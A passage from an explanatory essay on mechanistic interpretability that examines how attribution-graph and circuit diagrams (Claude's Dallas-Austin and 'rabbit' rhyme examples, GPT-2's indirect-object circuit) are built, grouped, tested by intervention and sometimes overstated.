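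The author then decides which arrows to keep. One group often influences another by several routes of different lengths, and drawing them all would clutter the diagram. For the multiple-choice question about World War II, for example, Ameisen and colleagues left out a direct route to the answer "B" and a route through "say B" features, and mentioned this in brackets.

*ADAG* keeps only the 50 strongest arrows between groups in its Texas figure and hides any group left without one. An appendix shows the full version. A fixed rule like this is easier to check than an author's selection, but the cutoff of 50 is still a choice, and the rule can hide a group whose influence is spread over many weak arrows.

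### Where to place the boxes

Readers naturally take a box's height as a sign of when something happens. In the graphs in Ameisen and colleagues' methods paper, height corresponds to the model layer. In the case studies by Lindsey and colleagues, it corresponds to the length of the longest path from the prompt to the node. In these, edges still always point upwards, but two nodes at the same height can be many layers apart.

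Authors have more freedom when they arrange the boxes of a schematic. Ameisen and colleagues note next to one set of diagrams that a box's position doesn't indicate a position in the prompt unless they say so. This is harmless when the claim doesn't depend on word order. But a schematic of the "rabbit" poem without positions would leave out the main evidence for planning, which is that the features for the planned word are active at the line break and that changing them affects the rhyme only when it is done there.

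Grouping features can also leave boxes with no single order, even if the layout suggests one. For example, the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the per-layer graph, so drawing them as two boxes would require arrows in both directions. If an author draws only the arrow from Copenhagen to Denmark, the interaction looks like a single step.

### The Dallas figure in three versions

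The Dallas example appears as a full interactive graph, as a supernode diagram in the paper, and as a simpler figure in Anthropic's post for the general public. According to the paper, "Texas" and "say a capital" features promote "Austin" in the last step, both directly and through "say Austin" features.

The diagram focuses on the route through Texas and omits the direct positive edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues describe those edges in a later section about patterns that recur across graphs, but they don't say there how strong the edges are. A reader with only the diagram can't tell whether the route through Texas accounts for nearly all of the model's answer or only part of it.

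The two-step account also leaves out a feature in the late layers that makes "Austin" less likely. This feature tends to be active just when "Austin" is the likely next word. The team found a similar feature for "rabbit" in the poem. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they don't know why these features are so common. Every group in the account makes "Austin" more likely, so the diagram can show why "Austin" was the most likely answer but not what kept its probability from going higher.

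Anthropic's post reduces the example to two steps. In its figure caption, the model first extracts the state that Dallas is in and then identifies that state's capital. According to the text, the model connects features for "Dallas is in Texas" to a separate concept for "the capital of Texas is Austin". The paper's account has no group of features for that second fact. Instead, "Texas" and "say a capital" features together support "Austin". The post therefore presents an interaction between two groups of features as a stored fact.

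The diagram omits the shortcut, but readers of the paper can find it in the text or the interactive graph. The post's wording rules out a shortcut, so its readers have no reason to look for one.

### What automated grouping changes

Grouping by hand is slow, so several teams have tried to automate it. The simplest approach is in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, where Patel, Zhang and Hu had GPT-5 mini write a short description of every feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one.

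They compared the results with 15 hand-annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B. To test whether the groups made sense, they gave a language model a description of a group and asked it which one of ten features belonged to that group.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 33.7 | 6.6 | 67% |
| Automated, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 81% |
| Automated, top 200 features | 88.5 | 8.1 | 82% |
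| Automated, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22% |

The automated groups did better on this test, which checks whether feature descriptions match, but the test favors them because the program sorts features by those same descriptions. A person may have good reason to group features that play the same role in a prompt even if their descriptions differ, as with the box for Michael Jordan. On a second test, which used example texts instead of feature descriptions, the hand-made groups scored 82% and the automated groups 83%.

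The table also shows that the number of boxes is a poor guide to how many features they contain. Going from the top 50 features to the whole graph increases the number of grouped features almost eightfold but adds only about one box.

Patel and colleagues say graphs have roughly 585 features at the pruning setting they used in this comparison. By that figure, people grouped about 6% of the features and the program about 35%. These shares are approximate because the 585 comes from a discussion of costs and isn't reported as the average of the 15 graphs. The figure doesn't apply to their test on capital cities, where they pruned much harder and the program grouped an average of 26.8 of the 44.6 features per graph.

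A diagram can capture a larger share of the influence than its share of the features. The hand-made Dallas drawing on Neuronpedia, for example, contains about 2% of the features but has a replacement score of 0.30. So the 6% figure doesn't mean that hand-made diagrams miss 94% of what matters.

The test on capital cities used 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The program produced a box for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the right features were in the graph but the program didn't group them, and in the last they were missing from the pruned graph. This is good evidence that the program can find an expected step, but it doesn't show that the rest of each drawing was right, because the researchers didn't test whether the program also found shortcuts.

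The program had much more trouble with arithmetic. On about 200 addition problems, it produced 1,885 groups, and only 12 had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to a digit or symbol in the prompt, or to the output of some number. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the same feature-picking test. So groups can be coherent and easy to label but show almost nothing about how the model calculates.

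Automation also doesn't remove the author's judgement about what is interesting. Patel and colleagues instructed the language model to produce a "cohesive" graph that brings out the main meaning of the prompt, to leave most purely grammatical features ungrouped, and to prefer groups that connect to others over any that look "like an isolated curiosity". These rules make the figure readable, but they push every drawing towards a single connected story. Their advantage over a person's habits is that anyone can read and change them.

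Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond to four or five related prompts. They use fixed thresholds to assign each feature one of four roles, such as responding to one particular word or promoting a particular output. For the Dallas prompt, this put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups and gave a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for the hand-made drawing. The four roles are themselves a simplification. When the researchers clustered the features without them, the best number of types ranged from 8 to 13, depending on the method.

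They also tested whether the groups could be used to change the model's answer. They took prompts about 49 other states, suppressed the features for each state and added features from the Dallas graph, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did so for 40 states with the automated groups and 38 with the hand-made ones. With the features that ranked highest by influence, the best result was 6 states, even though that set had about ten times as much influence on average as the hand-made features. A feature's rank in the graph is therefore a poor guide to whether it carries the specific answer.

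Some of that gap comes from the test itself. For each state, the researchers tried seven combinations of the labelled groups but only one set of the top-ranked features. In an earlier run, they labelled the top-ranked features and tried combinations of those too, and success was higher, at 63% to 82% of states. Labels help by showing which features to change together, but the extra attempts probably also helped.

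*ADAG* groups neurons by which words in the prompt drive them and which outputs they raise or lower. Two neurons count as similar only if they match on both measures, which keeps neurons with opposite effects out of the same box. In its Texas graph, this produced a separate group that suppresses the capitals of southern states. Switching that group off raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. The effect is small, but the two-step account of Claude leaves out this kind of opposing influence.

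The researchers still chose the number of groups by hand, using 64 for this task. The groups scored 0.19 on a standard measure of separation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that they overlap. So the boxes are not sharply separated, even when a program draws them. The boxes also depend on which units are grouped. When Patel and colleagues applied their program to Gemma's neurons instead of transcoder features, it grouped only 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of the features. For the question about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the box for Vermont appeared only in the version with features.

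## Testing the arrows by intervening on the model

An arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" implies that, in the original model, making the Texas features less active should also make the "say Austin" features less active and "Austin" less likely. Researchers check such predictions by intervening on that model.

### How researchers run the test

In the procedure that Ameisen and colleagues use, a researcher picks a group of features and multiplies the activity of each by a factor $M$. A factor of 0 switches a feature off, and −1 reverses it. Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, the researcher also chooses the last layer at which to apply the change. Up to that layer, the output $y^{\ell}$ of each MLP layer the feature writes to becomes

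$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\, a_s\, W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell}$$

where $a_s$ is the feature's original activity and $W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell}$ is what it writes to that layer. At $M = -1$, the change subtracts the feature's contribution twice.

The researchers calculate these outputs once and hold them fixed. Adding the change at each layer as the model runs could count the same effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already alter what layer 3 computes. After the last chosen layer, the model recomputes the MLP outputs but keeps the attention patterns from the original run. The researchers then record each later group's activity, as a percentage of its original activity, and the change in the output probabilities.

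Lindsey and colleagues ran this test on every group in the Dallas diagram. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

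The swap from Texas to California, which made the model answer "Sacramento", is a stricter test. The researchers found the California features by tracing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Almost any large disturbance can stop a model from saying "Austin", but very few would make it name the capital of California. The swap also worked with places that aren't US states, although some needed a stronger intervention. The swap doesn't show how much the Texas route normally contributes, since a strong enough intervention could override the direct route from Dallas to Austin.

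Arithmetic also lets researchers predict specific effects of an intervention. In a list of academic references, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted 1995 as the year of a journal volume, partly through a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as the labels imply.

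Other results match the diagram less closely. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such patterns.

### What the test can't establish

Some of the agreement between graph and model follows from the method. If a "Dallas" feature contributes 2 to the input of a "Texas" feature, reversing the Dallas feature's sign changes that contribution to −2. With attention fixed, the result of the experiment depends on nearly the same linear effects that produced the arrow, so the Texas feature is almost certain to weaken. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct effects are "nearly forced" to agree with the graph, and that they are guaranteed to agree when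 the change extends up to the target feature's layer.

The effects further along the path are the informative part of the test. If the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C and C promoting a word, then inhibiting A weakens B more or less automatically, but whether C and the word also weaken depends on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues note that the prediction can fail because mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm the effect, or because the multi-step path may not exist in the model. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

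*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* includes a control that separates a feature's direct effect on the output from its effect through other features. The researchers studied why Qwen3 models write "an" when the next word will be "accountant". Strengthening the "accountant" features to five times their usual activity made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong. When the researchers froze all other features, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly, the same change did harm as often as it helped. This supports the arrow from "accountant" to the intermediate "say a/an" features, which a change in the output alone would not have done.

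The strength of an intervention also affects what it can show. To change the output, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activity instead of switching them off. When they added features from another prompt, they often set them far above their normal activity. For instance, to make the model give synonyms of "small" instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues used six times the activity that the synonym features had on their original prompt, though the model's answer switched at about four times.

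One likely reason is that an intervention captures only part of a mechanism. The change stops at a chosen layer, and error nodes or features outside the group may carry the same information. Reversing a transcoder feature makes its value negative, which never happens in normal use, so it puts the model in a state it wouldn't otherwise reach. This tests whether the feature can change the answer when pushed hard, but testing whether the model needs the feature for this answer requires switching it off. A figure that reports only the results of reversing features may make a minor route look essential.

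Ameisen and colleagues also typically try several last layers for the intervention and use the one with the largest effect, so the published percentages are closer to a best case than an average. They try several because a change that stops too early misses much of what the features write, while in one that stops too late, the fixed outputs block the knock-on effects the researchers want to see. Comparing the effects across last layers tests the graph better than looking only at the largest one. In the acronym example, the graph shows the "Analytics" features acting through groups at layer 13 and beyond, so the effect of suppressing them should level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the change extends further.

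Most of these experiments change whole groups of features at once. If researchers weaken every Dallas feature and the Texas group responds, the result gives some support to the arrow between the two boxes, but it doesn't test the dozens of arrows between individual features. The group could pass the test because of one strong feature even if the others do nothing. If attention is held fixed, the experiment also can't show whether the change would have made the model attend to different words.

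### How well the graph predicts what happens

To go beyond hand-picked cases, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence shown in the graph for each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.72.

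That is good evidence that strong influence in the graph usually means a real effect in the model. But the comparison uses absolute values, so it doesn't test whether an arrow correctly shows one feature exciting another rather than inhibiting it. It also compares rankings rather than sizes. Each change covered only a few layers, starting at the feature's own, a range the researchers call arbitrary. Some pairs were presumably direct neighbours, for which agreement is nearly automatic, so the correlation for knock-on effects alone could be lower.

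A second experiment compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. The researchers made the same change in both and measured how similarly they responded. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the responses was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error, which also reflects differences in size, was about 0.4.

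The errors compounded over later layers. The direction of the response drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The team suspects that holding the normalisation factors constant in the replacement model causes much of the error in size. They conclude that the graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. An arrow between neighbouring layers therefore deserves more trust than a long chain of arrows from the prompt to the answer, even though a schematic is usually meant to explain the whole chain.

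The researchers acknowledge that these results seem at odds with the many successful interventions in the case studies. This may be partly because a case study needs only a rough effect in the right direction, such as making "Sacramento" the top answer, while the broader experiment compares the model's whole internal response.

### The "rabbit" diagram

The rhyme-planning diagram has had more follow-up than most schematics, including tests by other researchers on other models. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

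The graph showed activity at the line break, before the second line began. Features on "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. A second graph, for the word "like", showed the "rabbit" features also promoting features for comparisons. This suggests that the model worded the line to lead up to the planned word.

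The interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. They also tried suppressing both planned words and adding a feature for "green" at each position in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the added word in 70% of cases.

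These tests are on the model's output and involve knock-on effects over several words, so the method does not guarantee that they will succeed. But the 70% measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers insert, not how often it makes its own. The team had found words that the model planned itself in only about half of the poems. The inserted words also often broke the rhyme, as when "green" followed a line ending in "fall". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the features represent the animal as well as the word.

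### Where other models keep the rhyme

Later studies separate two claims in the diagram. The first, forward planning, is that the model represents a word or rhyme before reaching it, and that this representation affects the word it eventually writes. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also shapes the words in between.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity over 85 lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for another rhyme. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activity at a single position in a new poem. When they did this at the last word of the first line, the second line took on the new rhyme in every model. Doing it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Like Ameisen and colleagues,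 they used the layer and position with the largest effect for their main results.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method and models of up to 70 billion parameters. They replaced the activity at one position with activity from a poem that had a different first rhyme, then counted how often the second line took the other rhyme:

| Model | Replaced at last word | Replaced at line break |
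|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

These figures come from changing all layers at once, in 100 samples from five pairs of poems. When Ma and Rui changed the activity at the line break in only the best single layer of Gemma 3 27B, the model produced the other rhyme 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%). In control experiments at the last word in two of the models, they replaced the activity with zeros or with activity from an unrelated sentence. This almost never produced the other rhyme, so the effect depends on the particular rhyme and not just on disturbing the model.

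A simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but the models didn't seem to use it. A box labelled "planned rhyme" at that position could therefore describe the information correctly even if the arrow leaving it was wrong.

Ma and Rui also found a case where testing components one at a time would have missed the mechanism. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the output of any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect, and neither did replacing the top three together. Replacing five produced the other rhyme in 46% of samples. A stricter test, which isolated the path from the last word through those five heads, produced it in 57%. Replacing a group of components is sometimes the only way to see an effect, but it leaves each component's role unclear.

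Even in the Gemma models, the line break isn't the only place that matters. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma 3 27B from attending to the line break, it could still rhyme and plan well using the last word. Blocking only the last word also did little damage, but blocking both hurt performance. The single planning location in the "rabbit" diagram thus has some support in a few other models, but most of the models in these studies carry the rhyme from the last word of the line.

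### Whether models plan a word or a sound

The diagram names particular words, "rabbit" and "habit", but there is less evidence for this part in models other than Claude. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards "night" or "light", which rhyme. They could change the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than steering towards a rhyme had. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger models.

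*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports similar evidence from Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most couplets, the early features represented parts of a sound, such as a vowel or a final consonant. The circuit in the larger models also differed from the one drawn for Claude. Features that detect the approaching end of the second line made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. A few couplets had features for a specific word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" in the phrase "in the night".

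In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it met two conditions. It had to promote a specific later word, and suppressing it early had to change the next word, change at least one word in between and remove the later word. No feature met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final step, so the model seems to have improvised.

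This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence of planning that Maar and colleagues report in models with only 1 billion parameters. A model that keeps track of the rhyme sound but selects the word only at the end could pass their test and fail the one Nainani and colleagues used. The poetry result also comes from a single prompt. In coding tasks, the same small model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within a single task. When it had to sort pairs by their second element, for example, suppressing a feature for a later "1" made it close the bracket too soon, and the program failed its test.

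### Whether the plan shapes the line

The evidence for the arrow from "rabbit" to "like" is mixed. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B from a rhyme with "wing" to a rhyme with "light", the second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure this effect across models, they removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete what remained. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, although the prompt no longer included a line to rhyme with. The words in the middle must have made that rhyme more likely.

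*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found little sign of this in Qwen3. The researchers multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a new rhyme by 7, values they found by trial and error. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% when it rhymed normally, so the forward part of the plan worked. The words in between also changed, but when the researchers kept steering towards the new rhyme, the model was just as likely to reach it from the original wording as from the new wording.

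The results may differ because the tests were different. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any rhyme had to come from the wording alone. The Qwen3 experiment left the first line and the steering in place, and these may have been strong enough to hide a small contribution from the wording. Its search for rhyme features also missed some of them. Most likely, many models adjust their wording somewhat towards a rhyme, but the evidence that a model organises a whole line around a specific planned word still comes largely from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

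Outside researchers can't settle whether the drawing describes Haiku accurately because, as Maar and colleagues point out, the model is closed and the original evidence consists of a few examples. The follow-up studies can still show that the drawing doesn't describe language models in general.

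## Whether one diagram stands for one mechanism

Anyone can download GPT-2 small, so outside researchers have tested its best-known circuit diagram far more than the "rabbit" diagram. Wang and colleagues published it in 2022, and researchers were still finding new things about the circuit in 2026. Their findings are relevant to any diagram whose caption refers to "the circuit" for a task.

### The indirect-object circuit

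The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the right name's score minus the other name's. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

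In the researchers' account, the model finds the names in the sentence, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the name that remains. Three classes of attention heads do most of this:

- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) work at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from that name.
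- Name mover heads also work at "to". They attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two smaller classes, previous token heads and induction heads, give the model a second way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers lower the score of whichever name they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. Backup name movers contribute little until something disables the regular ones.

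To decide where to draw arrows, the researchers ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people. They replaced it only on the paths that lead directly to the heads they were studying, and drew an arrow if this changed the logit difference on average over many sentences. Each arrow therefore describes a causal effect in the original model, whereas the arrows in an attribution graph need further testing to show that. But an arrow doesn't show what information passes along it. For example, the arrow from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers carries two signals, the name to avoid and the position to avoid, and the position matters more.

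The account also led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a short sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

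### Where the circuit was incomplete

To test faithfulness, the researchers kept the 26 heads in the circuit and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average over sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical chains of heads, either of which can produce the answer alone, like the inputs to an OR gate. A diagram showing only one chain would score perfectly. Removing components one at a time wouldn't reveal the omission either, because the intact chain would still produce the answer. If the model needed both chains, as with an AND gate, removing any part of either would break the behaviour, so the standard tests would find both.

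GPT-2 small has something close to the OR case. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, they expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and they added eight of those heads to the diagram as backup name movers. Only four of these closely resemble the regular name movers. One of the other four normally attends mostly to the first mention of the subject and copies it.

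This led them to a stricter criterion, completeness. If $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model and $F$ the average logit difference, then removing any set of heads $K$ from both should leave them performing about equally well:

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right| \approx 0$$

There are too many possible sets of heads to test them all. The circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, when they built sets one head at a time and chose each head to widen the gap as much as possible. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning, so the researchers couldn't say what was missing from the diagram.

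The paper also reports a simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, that had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. A smaller gap is better, so the less complete circuit did better on the measure that papers most often report.

### How the test affects the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices researchers make when they switch off parts of a model. For example, they can switch off whole components or single connections, and replace an activation with zero, an average or its value on another prompt. The seven earlier papers it compares used seven different combinations. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by switching off whole heads.

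The choice of replacement value helps define what the circuit has to do. Averaging over similar sentences removes only what varies between them. If every sentence in the average repeats a name, the average still contains the information that some name repeats, and the circuit never has to detect it. Wang and colleagues therefore used sentences with three different names. But those sentences keep the grammar of the originals, so heads outside the circuit can still indicate that a name should come next.

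Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores depended heavily on such choices, for this circuit and for others. They conclude that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit. A caption that gives "87% faithful" without the method is therefore hard to interpret, and two such percentages from different papers aren't comparable.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents formal statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it and whether it contains anything unnecessary. The paper applies them to six published circuits. Circuits built into a model by hand matched the ideal, while circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. This is some evidence that a circuit can pass every test, and that the shortfalls reflect the discovered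 circuits rather than impossible standards.

### One head with two kinds of input

The 15 templates put the names in two orders, so the answer is either the first name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", or the second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The 2022 diagram covers both orders.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. For every head that attended strongly to some word, they looked for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would make the head stop attending to that word. They then measured how much the circuits for different sentences overlapped, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

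The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two distinct groups, one for each name order, and the template's wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped mainly by wording, which the GPT-2 results alone gave no reason to expect.

The largest difference in GPT-2 was in the input to head 9 in layer 9, one of the main name movers. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark that name with a signal the researchers label "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the match makes the name mover attend to the right name. When the answer is the first name, this mechanism can't work, and the name mover relies on more general cues about repeated structure. The 2022 diagram shows the same box with the same incoming arrows for both cases.

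A language model wrote the signal labels, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals had a label that fit the signal's strongest examples reliably better than it fit random text. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. But the split into two groups doesn't depend on the labels, because the researchers grouped the circuits by their connections and signals.

The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components for the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between those components were language-specific. The Spanish and Portuguese circuits were the hardest to tell apart. A diagram that names only the components would look much the same for all four languages.

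### Two mechanisms in one drawing

Most methods for finding circuits average each connection's importance over a dataset and keep the top few per cent. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the dataset contains two mechanisms. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a mix of addition problems and an entity-binding task, in which the model reads which object is in each box and then has to name the contents of one. A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model.

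| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding each fail on the other's task, so they differ in ways that matter. Yet the mixed dataset yields one circuit that does well on both. Of its connections, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of two different circuits, which can't be seen from its high scores.

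A circuit found on one version of a task may not work on another. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of content. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones. Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86 and neither did in 7. One circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth.

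The 86 one-way pairs are ambiguous. A circuit that handles sentences with three people may also handle sentences with two because it contains the simpler mechanism plus something extra. The 7 pairs that failed both ways are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms, and they include indirect-object variants in all three models. The researchers then tried to detect such differences automatically by grouping examples with similar patterns of important connections before looking for a circuit. This separated the variants in all 7 pairs, but for the other 129 it was not consistently more informative than splitting the data at random.

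### Several circuits for the same sentences

Even for a fixed set of sentences, a model may contain more than one subgraph that can perform the task. Méloux and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025 with simple networks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such subgraphs in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They searched for a circuit that performs the task with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first.

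The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%, which is close to chance. Both put the right name ahead on every test sentence. On eight other sets of grammar and coding prompts, the two circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

The researchers also ran the search 20 times and found only 11 connections that every circuit contained. The overlap between pairs of circuits is better evidence of how similar they are, because the intersection of 20 sets shrinks quickly even when the sets are similar. A connection with an 80% chance of appearing in each circuit has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20.

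Starting from those 11 connections, they found a circuit with three, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. It gets 86.7% of the sentences right. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. Without the connections that would direct its attention, the head probably attends to every position equally. It would then lower the score of "John" twice, because "John" appears twice, and the score of "Mary" only once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, the three-connection circuit solves the task by a method that contributes little to the model's normal operation.

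Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits, unlike backup heads, are all active when the model runs normally. Their evidence that the circuits are sufficient is strong, but the three-connection example suggests that a sufficient circuit needn't be the one the model depends on. Their criterion was also lenient, because a circuit only had to rank one name above another. When they used a different search method and required the circuit to match the model's full output distribution, the lowest overlap between two circuits rose from 0.06 to 0.34. A stricter definition of the behaviour therefore reduces how much the circuits can differ, though the least similar pair still differs in most of its connections.

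They also removed the three connections from the full model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who tested the connections one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If the preference for "Mary" is roughly a sum of small contributions from thousands of connections, a vast number of subsets have nearly the same total. As long as the right name is preferred by a wide enough margin, these small differences don't change the answer. The proof relies on contributions adding up approximately linearly, which may hold better for a choice between two names than for a long chain of reasoning.

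### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A diagram titled "the addition circuit" suggests that the same parts of the model compute the answer to each addition problem and that those parts have some special connection to addition. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) call these properties consistency and specificity. They tested both on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, easy science exam questions, and hard science exam questions.

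For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by estimated importance and took the top 10% as the circuit for that example, $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they set the parts in a task's own circuit to zero and recorded how far accuracy on that task fell. They then zeroed each of the other five tasks' circuits in turn, measured the same task's accuracy each time, and subtracted the average drop from the first one. A difference near zero means that the other tasks' circuits matter about as much to the task, on average, as its own does.

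They repeated everything with two methods for estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP, and at two levels of detail:

| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap between the two methods (Jaccard) | 0.23 | 0.16 |

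Circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers recur from example to example, but they're barely specific to their task. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.23 for the two methods' circuits for the same task.

The main reason is that the same MLP layers rank highly for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. Addition depends on these components, but largely because the model needs them for any task.

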